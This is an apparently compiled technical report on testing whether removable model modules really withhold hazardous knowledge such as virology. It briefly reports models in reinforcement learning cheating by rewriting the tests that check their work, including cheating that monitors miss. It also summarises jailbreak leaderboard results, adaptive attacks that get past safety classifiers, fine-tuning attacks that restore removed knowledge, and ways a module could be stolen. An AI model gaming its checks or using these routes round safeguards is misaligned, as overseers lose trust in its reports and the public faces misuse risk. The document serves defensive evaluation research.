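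Even a long search for prompts may fail to elicit a capability that the model has. Light fine-tuning often exposed such hidden skills in the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, so testers can use it to check prompting results even when the public cannot fine-tune the model.

Two more recent studies suggest how little of that training can be enough. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, trained as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95%. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that bringing out knowledge a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it, and that a single example is sometimes enough.

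This difference suggests a test for leftover virology knowledge. A tester could fine-tune the module-off model and the filtered model on the same few examples, then compare their scores on new questions. If the module-off model improves much faster, it probably already had virology knowledge that the prompts didn't elicit. If both improve equally slowly, both are probably learning the subject from scratch. Neither study tested this on a model with a removable module.

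### What 300 failures prove

Suppose that testers send 300 prompts to the shared model and none gets a dangerous answer. If every prompt has the same chance p of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about one prompt in 100 succeeds. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 prompts would expect ten successes and have about one chance in 20,000 of getting none. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but a test of this size can't establish that.

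| Failures without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 prompts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

Sending the same prompt repeatedly also counts as more attempts, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Many tests turn this randomness off and score a single answer, the one built from the most probable next token at each step. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead sampled 200 answers to each question. If c of n sampled answers are correct, they estimate the chance that k answers include at least one correct one as

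1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of the 200 answers are correct, a user who asks once has a 1% chance of getting a correct answer, and one who asks ten times has about a 10% chance.

The attacker still has to recognise the correct answer. Exploits are easy to check, because a program can run them against a copy of the target. Checking a virology procedure might take weeks of laboratory work, so one correct answer among 999 wrong ones may be of little use to a novice. Testers should therefore report how often the model answers correctly, as well as whether it ever does.

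The table assumes that attempts are independent, but in real tests they rarely are. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of ten questions. If success depends mainly on the question, the testers have effectively made only ten attempts, and if all ten fail, the true success rate could plausibly still be as high as 26%. They would learn more from 300 different questions.

An attacker can also use each failure to choose the next prompt. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) identified what a model had unlearned with up to 99.7% fewer queries than untargeted probing needed. Their attack recovered the forgotten questions, not the answers, but it shows how little counting failed random prompts can reveal about what a skilled attacker could do.

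Testers can account for such skill by giving the same expert team equal time with the module-off model and the filtered model. If the experts get no more virology from the module-off model than from the filtered one, they have found no evidence that restricted knowledge remains in the module-off model.

### Published tests on filtered and modular models

*Deep Ignorance* comes closest to this comparison. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered and unfiltered models on questions about hazardous biology, first with plain prompts and then with two kinds of prompt attack. They found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also had the models judge each possible answer without seeing the others, which makes guessing harder.

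On this harder version, the filtered models scored close to chance, and the prompt attacks did little to raise their scores. The filtered models also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. On that version, though, a prompt with 16 sample questions and answers drew more correct answers from them than from models protected by circuit breaking, which is training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful subject. Models with both protections resisted this prompt. A developer with a removable module might likewise want to suppress any virology knowledge left in the shared model, in addition to switching the module off.

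None of these models had instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show what a persistent user would get from an assistant in conversation. It also tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

There is even less evidence for GRAM. Roland and colleagues measured only next-token loss, before and after fine-tuning each model on 512 passages (about half a million tokens) from the missing subject. Fine-tuning is in one respect a harsher test than prompting, because it changes the weights. But they did not try prompting attacks on an instruction-tuned GRAM model, and nobody else appears to have published such a test since July 2026.

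### How well refusals and classifiers hold up

A developer who adopts removable modules would want better protection than refusals and classifiers already provide. The strength of these existing safeguards varies widely. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in July for the research organisation FAR.AI. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as jailbreaks that succeed on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations put together by experts.

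| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Finding a jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. On Gemini, 46% of the expert combinations worked, compared with 1.8% of the random ones, so a bound based on random prompts would have badly underestimated the risk from experts. The results also differed by subject. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology, where experts had found ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

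The zeros for Claude and GPT are encouraging, but Timm and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the prompt based on the model's responses. Zhu and colleagues used one on three older Claude models. Between 92% and 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology requests got past Anthropic's classifier, while the models lost less than 5% of their performance on scientific benchmarks. Neither study shows whether Fable 5 would resist the same attack.

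In tests since November 2023, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find them rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. For biological misuse, AISI measured a 40-fold increase in the time needed between two models released six months apart.

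Most of that improvement is in the subjects that companies chose to protect. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI attributes differences in robustness mostly to how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. A developer of removable modules would therefore have to compare them with the strongest current safeguards in the same field, because almost any restriction would look strong compared with a safeguard that can be broken in ten minutes.

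Several hours of expert work is an obstacle for a novice, but a skilled attacker who gets through can share the jailbreak with others. Those who use it get nearly all of the model's capability. Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost only 2% of its benchmark performance under the attack that most reliably got past the classifier. If a restricted module held the virology knowledge and the gate had switched it off, the same jailbreak would give them only the shared model's knowledge.

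## Inputs and data that differ from those used in training

Researchers have measured the shared model's knowledge mostly on text similar to the restricted module's training data, such as English papers from the same archive. The deployed system also encounters data that differ from those used to set the module's boundary, and distribution shift here means any such difference. The shared model's training data may include some virology text because that text was not labeled. Users may write in another language or ask for help with a practical problem, and the developer may keep training the model after the tests.

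### Sensitive text without a label

People cannot label billions of documents by hand, so developers use lists of terms and automatic classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues combined the two to find text on hazardous biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that at a setting that caught 98% of this text, only 44% of what the classifier flagged was about hazardous biology, and that filtering removed more than 8% of the training data. A less sensitive setting would flag less harmless text but miss more hazardous text.

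A model trained on filtered data still learns from every sensitive paper that was not labelled. Gradient routing may reduce this problem through absorption, in which unlabelled sensitive text tends to update mostly the module that already specialises in it.

Suppose a model trains on an unlabelled virology paper with its virology module on. The strength of the learning signal from each token is roughly 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. If the shared model alone gives "capsid" (the protein shell of a virus) a probability of 0.2, the signal is 0.8. If the module raises the probability to 0.9, the signal falls to 0.1, leaving a much smaller correction for every weight. In an MLP block, each neuron's output vector v changes in proportion to the neuron's activation a(h), so most of the remaining correction goes to neurons that respond strongly to virology and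 almost none goes to inactive ones.

According to the online essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, this works only if the module is large enough to hold the knowledge; otherwise, some of the knowledge will end up outside the module.

### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published selective gradient masking (SGTM), a form of gradient routing meant to withstand bad labels. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer as a restricted module and sort the training text into three groups:

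| Text | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled sensitive | Everything | Restricted module |
| Labelled general | Shared model | Shared model |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Everything | Everything |

Cloud and colleagues' method stops gradients at a component's output. This also changes the gradients of earlier layers and still lets sensitive text update some shared weights. SGTM computes all the gradients as usual, then sets the shared weights' gradients to zero.

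The first experiment used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted subject. The model had 64 million parameters, and its module held one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons per layer. The researchers hid the labels of a growing share of the Spanish stories. Filtering failed quickly because the model learned a good deal of Spanish from even a few missed stories. SGTM's removal of Spanish weakened much more slowly.

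To measure how much Spanish reached the shared model, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, then calculated

leakage = Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss / Spanish tokens the labels missed

In one test, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the researchers deleted the module, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Leakage, the ratio of the second token count to the first, was therefore about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

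Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly each kind of text would update each group of weights if no gradients were masked. Spanish stories produced far larger updates to the module than English ones did, but their updates to the shared weights were only slightly smaller. The researchers suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size, which leaves the mechanism partly unexplained.

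Spanish is also easy to separate because it has its own vocabulary and made up about 60% of the training tokens. The module therefore had plenty of labelled text to specialise on even when 40% of the labels were missing. In GRAM's main experiment, virology made up only about 0.25% of the data.

In a second experiment, closer to real conditions, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and restricted its knowledge of biology, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. They labelled each article with only its highest-scoring topic, so an article about medicine could contain unlabelled biology. For comparison, one filter removed the biology articles from the training data, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Each figure below is the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same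 loss.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, module off | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Filtering out biology | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Stricter filtering | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did. The filtered models exceed 100% on general subjects because they used the freed training steps for additional general text.

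Fine-tuning revealed little hidden biology knowledge. SGTM needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the ordinary model's loss, as many as the strictly filtered model needed. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. But when the researchers compared models of equal general ability, SGTM at first recovered faster than the model filtered only for biology, so it may have lost some of its biology knowledge only superficially.

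These settings would work badly for a vaccine laboratory, because with the module on, the model had only as much biology knowledge as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. A version with a larger module and less masking raised this to 70%, but left the model at 12% when the module was off.

### GRAM with half its labels missing

In a similar experiment on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-parameter GRAM model. On unlabelled batches, they ran every module and updated all the weights. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled text as general text.

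With all modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.99 for the other two.

To get this result, the researchers had to shrink the core MLP to 95% of the size of the reference model's MLP and each module to 1.25%, an eighth of the usual module size. They measured only the profile with every module off, so the experiment doesn't show whether such small modules would still give approved users good performance on virology. They attribute the advantage to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

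### Errors that follow a pattern

Both experiments that hid labels did so more or less evenly across the restricted text, whereas real labelling errors cluster. A list of English terms misses papers in Russian, and a classifier trained on journal articles may miss forum posts or laboratory notes. The missed documents resemble one another and differ from the labelled ones, which could leave the module with no neurons that respond to them. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

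The Wikipedia experiment included some natural errors of this kind, but the same classifier also selected the biology articles used for testing. The test therefore leaves out any type of biology that the classifier misses.

The closest evidence on patterned errors concerns behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied models that cheat during reinforcement learning, for instance by rewriting the test meant to check their work. They added two sets of neurons to a frozen model, one of them removable. When a monitor flagged an attempt as cheating, only the removable set learned from it. They designed the monitor to recognise one form of cheating and miss at least two others.

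When the researchers penalised flagged attempts instead of using routing, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to cheat on about 26% of attempts in a way the monitor missed. With routing, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero once they deleted the removable neurons. But the forms the monitor missed had never become common during that training, so the removable neurons had little of them to absorb. Six toy experiments with a much smaller model provide better evidence. In those experiments, catching some forms of cheating was enough to suppress the others, although the researchers also penalised flagged cheating in the version meant for release.

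This is encouraging for behaviours that share a common tendency, but facts may work differently. There is no particular reason to expect a module that learned about herpes viruses from labelled papers to absorb an unlabelled laboratory note on an unrelated virus.

### Questions in another language

If a developer's labels miss virology text in Persian, the shared model learns that material in Persian, and a user might be able to get some of it in English. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, ran a comparable test of transfer from English to Persian. They further trained an English model on Persian text from which they had removed particular facts, then asked it for those facts in Persian. The final model had 572 million parameters.

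When the researchers removed every Persian sentence that mentioned a fact's subject, most of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian. Facts about subjects that appear often in English text transferred more often, while facts about rarer, Persian-related subjects hardly transferred. Transfer might increase with a larger model or between two languages that share a script.

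Weak transfer between languages limits what someone can learn from the missed papers by asking in English, but it also makes an English-only test misleading. The shared model could fail every virology question in English and still answer the same questions correctly in Persian, and a user who doesn't speak Persian could ask them with a translation program.

Oji and colleagues also found two ways to get the measurement wrong. Removing only the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as a person and the city where they died, left enough clues for the model to learn it. When the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test were drawn at random, the model seemed to know far more than when they were similar to the right one. With random answers, a model that associates a Persian name with Iran can rule out Paris without knowing where the person died.

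Whether an unlearned model appears to have forgotten a fact can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) put 40 questions about supposedly forgotten facts into seven other languages. Across four unlearning methods, 2.95% of the answers leaked the facts, compared with average success rates of 73% to 84% for adversarial prompts in English. The leak rate was highest in German, at 10%, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The scoring counted words shared with a reference answer, so differences between scripts may explain part of this pattern. The comparison with English also mixes the effects of language and prompt type, because the translated questions were plain and the English prompts were adversarial. Testing plain questions in English and adversarial prompts in the other languages would separate the two effects.

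### From predicting papers to solving problems

GRAM's results measure how well a model predicts the next word of a virology paper, but someone who wants to misuse virology needs to complete a task. A model that predicts the paper poorly may still help with the task, because papers are full of names, measurements and references that are hard to predict and that the task may not require. The task may depend more on reasoning, statistics or general laboratory skill, which the shared model keeps.

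GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from about 40 million tokens of papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the shared model learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary computer code. With the module off, the model predicts security papers badly. Roland and colleagues did not test whether it can still find flaws in programs, which may depend mostly on understanding code.

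Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time with its module off and 99% with it on. If every step must succeed on the first try, the model completes 35% of the tasks with the module off (0.9^10) and 90% with it on. If the user can check each step and try it up to three times, and the attempts are independent, the module-off model's chance of success at each step rises to 99.9%, and it completes 99% of the tasks. The module's advantage nearly disappears, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Retries help much less where the user can't check a step, or where the missing knowledge makes every attempt fail in the same way.

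Conversely, a module may improve prediction without helping with a new kind of task. For example, Huang and Singh's private experts gave approved users no benefit on the sealed benchmark in that study.

Held-out tests on material unlike the training text could show whether a restriction extends beyond papers. Testers would run them on the four models used to judge prompting attacks, especially the module-off model and the model trained on filtered data. They could use questions about viruses that infect only bacteria in place of dangerous ones.

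| What changes | Held-out test | Warning sign in the module-off model |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The same questions in every major language of the training data | It beats the filtered model in one language only |
| Notation | The same facts as tables, formulas or sequence data | It beats the filtered model once the facts are no longer in prose |
| Task | Finding the flaw in an experiment or explaining an odd result | It beats the filtered model, though both predict papers equally badly |
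| Number of steps | Whole problems, with and without checks and retries | It completes nearly as many as the module-on model |

Professional translations help keep questions equally hard across languages. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used them in an experiment with chemistry as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The experiment trained and tested its models on the same questions. This is a reasonable way to measure whether memorised answers disappear, but it can't show whether a model could solve a new problem.

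The filtered model also needs better labels than those used to train the module. If a developer uses the same faulty labels for both models, both learn from the restricted papers that the labels missed, and comparing the models won't reveal the problem. In the GRAM experiment with half the labels missing, the filtered model was more capable in the restricted subjects than GRAM was, so matching it would have been weak evidence that the restriction worked.

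### Entanglement

Better labels and tests can't help if the restricted skill is inseparable from knowledge that everyone needs. Anthropic calls this a deeper open problem for data filtering and removable modules alike. The argument has four steps:

1. Restricted skills draw on general science. Virology needs cell biology, chemistry and statistics.
2. The shared model has to keep that science, because ordinary users rely on it.
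3. A strong enough model can derive specialist knowledge that nobody taught it.
4. The shared model will therefore regain the restricted skill, unless the developer also restricts some of the general science and takes useful ability away from everyone.

The Wikipedia results support the first step and give a rough measure of the loss from the last one. Dropping only the biology articles made the model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment, equivalent to training the ordinary model with 93% of the compute. With SGTM, the figure was 62%. Students and doctors would notice a loss like that if it carried over to a product.

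The third step matters most, and its strength probably differs by subject. Someone has to measure how strongly a particular antibody binds to a particular virus, because nobody can deduce it from a textbook. But a sufficiently able reader can find a flaw in a program by reading its code. Virology may therefore be easier to restrict than exploit-writing, at least where it depends on published measurements.

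The measured results partly address this concern. Up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's general performance stayed close to the reference, while its compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. If larger models were rapidly deriving what they had missed, one might expect that ratio to rise. With all the relevant neurons on, the NULLs models of Ghosal and colleagues also recalled facts from individual Wikipedia articles about as well as an ordinary transformer, so separation did not noticeably reduce how much they could store.

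That reply doesn't cover the most worrying case, because larger models still get better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The compute ratio also depends on how well a model predicts exact wording. A model could derive a working procedure without matching the words of any paper, so its loss on papers might hardly change as its ability to solve the problem improved. None of the modular experiments has tested derivation on real tasks, and a 5-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to what a frontier model could derive.

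A reader raised the same worry in the online discussion of a post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, asking whether GRAM remains useful once models can re-derive missing knowledge. The reply was that deriving virology from large amounts of supplied text takes extra computation, and that a developer running a closed model can monitor the text and step in. If so, removal would still slow attackers and make them easier to spot. This protection is weaker when a short question is enough for the model to work out the missing knowledge itself, and the developer cannot monitor a model that someone runs on their own machine.

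### Testing again after every change

GRAM's published measurements cover only the first stage of training, but a product then goes through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and keeps receiving new data while in use. Each of these later stages can return a restricted capability to the shared weights.

Instruction tuning adds virology capability to the shared weights if it includes expert answers about virology. Reinforcement learning can do the same without any virology papers. If a developer rewards the model for solving biology problems, training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the right answers, including reasoning in the shared weights. New data also covers subjects that were unknown when the developer wrote the labelling rules, such as a newly discovered virus that isn't on any list.

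Absorption offers little protection if the developer makes these changes to the public model while the module is off. The module then supplies no predictions and receives no updates, so the shared weights learn directly from any mislabelled virology data.

Ward and colleagues show that routing can continue after the first stage of training. During reinforcement learning, they freeze the original model and train only the two added sets of neurons. A developer could try the same method with restricted knowledge, but Ward and colleagues used it to remove cheating, and nobody has reported applying it to a GRAM model.

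Routing the new data also can't remove what the shared weights have already learned. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge out of a finished mixture-of-experts model and into removable experts. When the researchers used only SGTM's rule and then deleted those experts, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge, because the rule kept new text from updating the original experts but didn't remove the knowledge already in them. Their full method left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the biology score in the remaining weights until a separate clean-up step removed them. A developer who finds a leak after an update may therefore do better to return to the earlier version and repeat the update with corrected labels.

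Another approach is to make the forbidden subject harder to learn. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) briefly trains a copy of the model on the forbidden subject to find which neurons respond more strongly afterwards. It then pushes the inputs of those neurons far below zero, where their output barely changes and almost no gradient passes through. Because the method relies on stand-in data to predict which neurons later training would use, the model could still learn the subject through other neurons.

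Testers therefore have to rerun the held-out tests after each stage of training and each update. The module-off model's score can rise because of better general ability or because of new restricted knowledge, so testers also need to give the filtered model the same update, minus any virology that a careful check finds in it. If the module-off model rises from 36% to 44% and the filtered model from 30% to 37%, most of the gain probably comes from better general ability. If the filtered model instead stays at 30%, the update has probably added restricted knowledge to the shared weights, and the developer should look for the text responsible.

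In either case, the public gets a model that scores 44%. If that is enough to help someone cause harm, the developer has to hold back the update or add other safeguards, even if every label was correct. The developer also has to replace the test questions, because after a year of use they may be in the training data.

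## Replaced, rebuilt, stolen and tampered modules

The tests described so far measure what the shared model can do while the restricted module is off. An attacker could also train a substitute for the module, steal it or alter it, and a provider could serve a combination of modules other than the one testers approved. These cases involve different kinds of access, so they need different tests.

| Case | Access it needs | Test it calls for |
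|---|---|---|
| An attacker trains a replacement | The shared model's weights or a fine-tuning service, and text on the subject | Fine-tune the module-off model and a filtered model on growing amounts of text |
| A thief attaches a stolen module | A copy of the module and a shared model that it fits | Attach the module to each version of the shared model that outsiders might hold |
| An altered module passes as the approved one | Permission to change the module files or the list that names them | Try to load altered, mislabelled and outdated files |
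| A provider serves a different configuration | Control of the service | Compare the live service with the configuration that testers approved |

Anyone who has both the shared model's weights and a module that works with them can run the two on their own computer, without going through the gate.

### Training a replacement

An attacker with the shared model's weights can try to restore the missing virology knowledge by training the model on virology papers. They can change all the weights or train an adapter to replace the missing module.

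Roland and colleagues simulated a small version of this attack. For each removed domain, they took 512 passages of 1,024 tokens (about 0.5 million tokens) from the domain's training text. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on these passages for up to 200 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on other text from the domain. This favours the attacker, because a model trained repeatedly on so little text eventually memorises it and gets worse at predicting new text.

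They attacked filtered models and LoRA models in the same way, along with models that had gone through MaxEnt, an unlearning method. MaxEnt trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about text from the removed domain. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p(w) · log p(w)

summed over every possible next token w. Entropy is zero when the model is sure of one token and highest when it considers all tokens equally likely. For the 50,304 tokens in this model's vocabulary, the maximum is about 10.8. The training also penalises any rise in loss on text the model should still handle well. Roland and colleagues ran 2,000 steps of MaxEnt for each capability profile and tuned the balance between the two goals each time.

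These are the compute ratios on removed domains for the 800-million-parameter models, averaged over five profiles:

| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| LoRA, adapters removed | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| GRAM, modules off | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| MaxEnt | 0.459 | 0.906 |

Before the attack, MaxEnt seemed to have removed the most knowledge, although its results varied widely between runs. Training on half a million tokens then brought the model most of the way back to the reference, so the knowledge had still been in its weights.

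Anthropic describes GRAM as resisting this attack about as well as filtering. That is a fair description when both are compared with MaxEnt, but GRAM's ratio rose by 0.087, and filtering's rose by 0.048. GRAM's ratio also ended slightly above filtering's at every model size from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. One likely reason is that half of the sensitive batches had updated GRAM's shared weights. The developer can lower that share, but the rest of the model then performs somewhat worse. In the experiments on children's stories, the ratio after a similar attack was 0.78 when sensitive batches never updated the shared weights and 0.97 when they always did.

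The attack recovered more capability from GRAM when half of the training labels were missing. Roland and colleagues report that it raised GRAM's ratio from 0.60 to 0.76, closing nearly two thirds of the gap with filtering, which stayed at 0.85. GRAM's shared weights may have held some knowledge that the model didn't use until it was fine-tuned. It may also be that the filtered model had already learned from the unlabelled papers and had little left to learn from another half a million tokens. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

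### Why larger models seemed harder to attack

The attack recovered less as the models grew, and Anthropic concludes that getting around the protection became relatively harder and took relatively more resources. The figures below come from models with virology kept and the other three domains removed.

| Model size (parameters) | Attack text as a share of the domain's training text | GRAM before | GRAM after | Filtering after |
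|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 22% | 0.70 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 200 million | 5% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 800 million | 1.3% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 5 billion | 0.2% | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At 50 million parameters, the attacked models predicted the removed domains better than a reference model trained on everything, but at 5 billion the attack barely helped. However, the training data grew with model size while the attack data stayed at 0.5 million tokens. Relative to the reference model's training data, the attack on the largest model used about a hundredth as much text as the attack on the smallest. Roland and colleagues expected the recovery to shrink for this reason.

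A fixed budget is realistic if the useful text is scarce, because an attacker can't collect more of it for a larger model. In that case, the downward trend is reassuring. If the text is public, the attacker can collect as much as the developer did. To match the 22% share at 5 billion parameters, the testers would have needed about 54 million tokens per domain.

### How limited the attacker was

This attacker was limited more by text than by computing power. Two hundred passes over 0.5 million tokens is about 105 million tokens of training, less than 1% of the 800-million-parameter model's earlier training. Anyone who could do that much training could probably do several times as much. Roland and colleagues say that their test represents a limited adversary, and that with much more text or computation, even filtered models should partly recover.

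Roland and colleagues' own LoRA modules suggest how far that recovery could go. They built these adapters for access control, but an attacker with the filtered base could build them the same way. The virology adapter, trained on about 40 million tokens of published papers, plus general text, brought the 800-million-parameter model to a compute ratio of 0.95 on virology. Removing the module may therefore only delay an attacker who holds the shared weights if the subject has a large public literature.

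### A larger fine-tuning attack on filtered models

The attacker had far more text in the fine-tuning experiments in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues first built their filter from a list of terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 papers related to hazardous biology. About 91% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data without further review. The rest could go to a classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, which separated hazardous biology from harmless text that used the same words. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

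Each 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens, with more high-quality and specialist text in the last 50 billion. The stricter version of the filter dropped every document that the term list flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the last. The milder version did the same in the main phase but let the classifier decide in the last, where it dropped about 5%. Neither version noticeably harmed the models' general abilities.

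The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the papers that had supplied the term list. Training made two passes through the papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Two of the runs changed all the weights, and two trained LoRA adapters, which is the closest published equivalent of building a replacement module. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, as measured by their answers to questions on hazardous biology. Earlier defences added to finished models typically failed within a few hundred steps.

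In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 80,000 of the documents that their classifier had rated most hazardous. For the same number of tokens, the models learned less from these documents than from the scientific papers. A test that uses poorly chosen text can therefore make a model look more resistant than it is.

A budget of 300 million tokens is still small, less than a thousandth of the tokens used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining good text. Creating the collection of papers and the related test questions cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable text, plus expert time. It is unknown how much a more dangerous collection would cost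 or how well it would work.

Their result seems to conflict with the success of the LoRA adapters, which needed only 40 million tokens. Part of the difference may come from how much each reference model had learned. The 800-million-parameter reference had seen about 40 million tokens labelled as virology, so an attacker with the same papers could match it in roughly one pass through them. The unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model had probably learned from far more biology. The two results also use different measures, and a model can learn to predict the vocabulary and style of virology papers without being able to answer hard questions about them.

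### Plotting recovery against data and computation

Recovery depends heavily on how much new text and computation are used, so testers would learn little from a single recovery score. They would learn more by plotting recovery against the amount of new text, with a separate curve for each amount of computation. They would need the same curves for a filtered model as a baseline.

Suppose the module-off model and the filtered model both score about 0.6 after training on 0.5 million tokens of virology text, but the module-off model reaches 0.8 after 20 million tokens and the filtered model after 50 million. A test that stopped at 0.5 million tokens would find no difference, even though the knowledge left in the shared weights lets an attacker reach 0.8 with 30 million fewer tokens.

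Shilov and colleagues used this kind of measure when they counted the biology text needed to undo their method, but they judged recovery by next-token loss. A developer concerned about misuse would also plot the share of practical problems the model solves and mark the level at which it becomes useful to an attacker. The amount of training needed to reach that level is an estimate of what it would take to build a replacement.

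### Hosted fine-tuning and released weights

If a developer releases the shared model's weights, it can't limit how much text or computation an attacker uses, or how many attempts they make. It also can't monitor the training or withdraw the result. The recovery curve therefore has to extend to the largest budget a serious attacker could plausibly have.

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples, then train and serve it themselves without releasing the weights. The provider can inspect the examples, limit their number and test the new model before anyone uses it. If the provider allows each account 0.5 million tokens, the attack by Roland and colleagues is a fairly realistic test, except that an attacker could open several accounts and needs only one success. Screening the examples may miss relevant text that avoids the usual terms, so the provider should also test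 the trained model for restricted knowledge.

Approved customers can also put restricted knowledge into new modules by fine-tuning. If a vaccine laboratory trains its own adapter on unpublished virology data, the adapter will contain restricted knowledge, although the developer never designed it as a restricted module. The laboratory could then use the adapter in a public chatbot, even though the original module would be turned off there. The provider can prevent this by giving every customer adapter the same access restrictions as the data and modules used to train it.

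### Stealing a module

An attacker who steals a module doesn't have to train a replacement. In GRAM's 800-million-parameter model, a module's 49.2 million weights take up about 98 MB at two bytes each, compared with 1.6 GB for the reference model of that size. In the 5-billion-parameter version, a module is about 0.7 GB and the reference model 10 GB. At 100 megabits per second, the 98 MB module would take about 8 seconds to copy and the 1.6 GB model about two minutes. A company that monitors its network for unusually large outgoing transfers would be less likely to notice the theft of a module.

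The module is useless without the shared model, because its neurons work on vectors that the shared model computes. On a hosted service, a thief has to steal both. Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could also release the shared model openly with the modules deleted. A thief could then download the shared model and would only need to steal the 98 MB module file.

A module's value to a thief depends on how hard it would be to rebuild. A module trained on published papers mainly saves the thief time, but one trained on a company's private code or a laboratory's unpublished results may contain knowledge the thief couldn't get any other way. The second kind deserves stronger protection, even if its subject sounds less dangerous.

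An operator can reduce the risk by keeping restricted modules off the servers that handle public requests. Someone who broke into one of those servers would then find only the shared model. The operator would have to reserve some machines for approved users, which would waste capacity if few users were approved.

### Attaching a module to a later version

Developers update their models often, so a stolen module might stop working after the next update. Roland and colleagues did not test whether a GRAM module works with a later version of its shared model.

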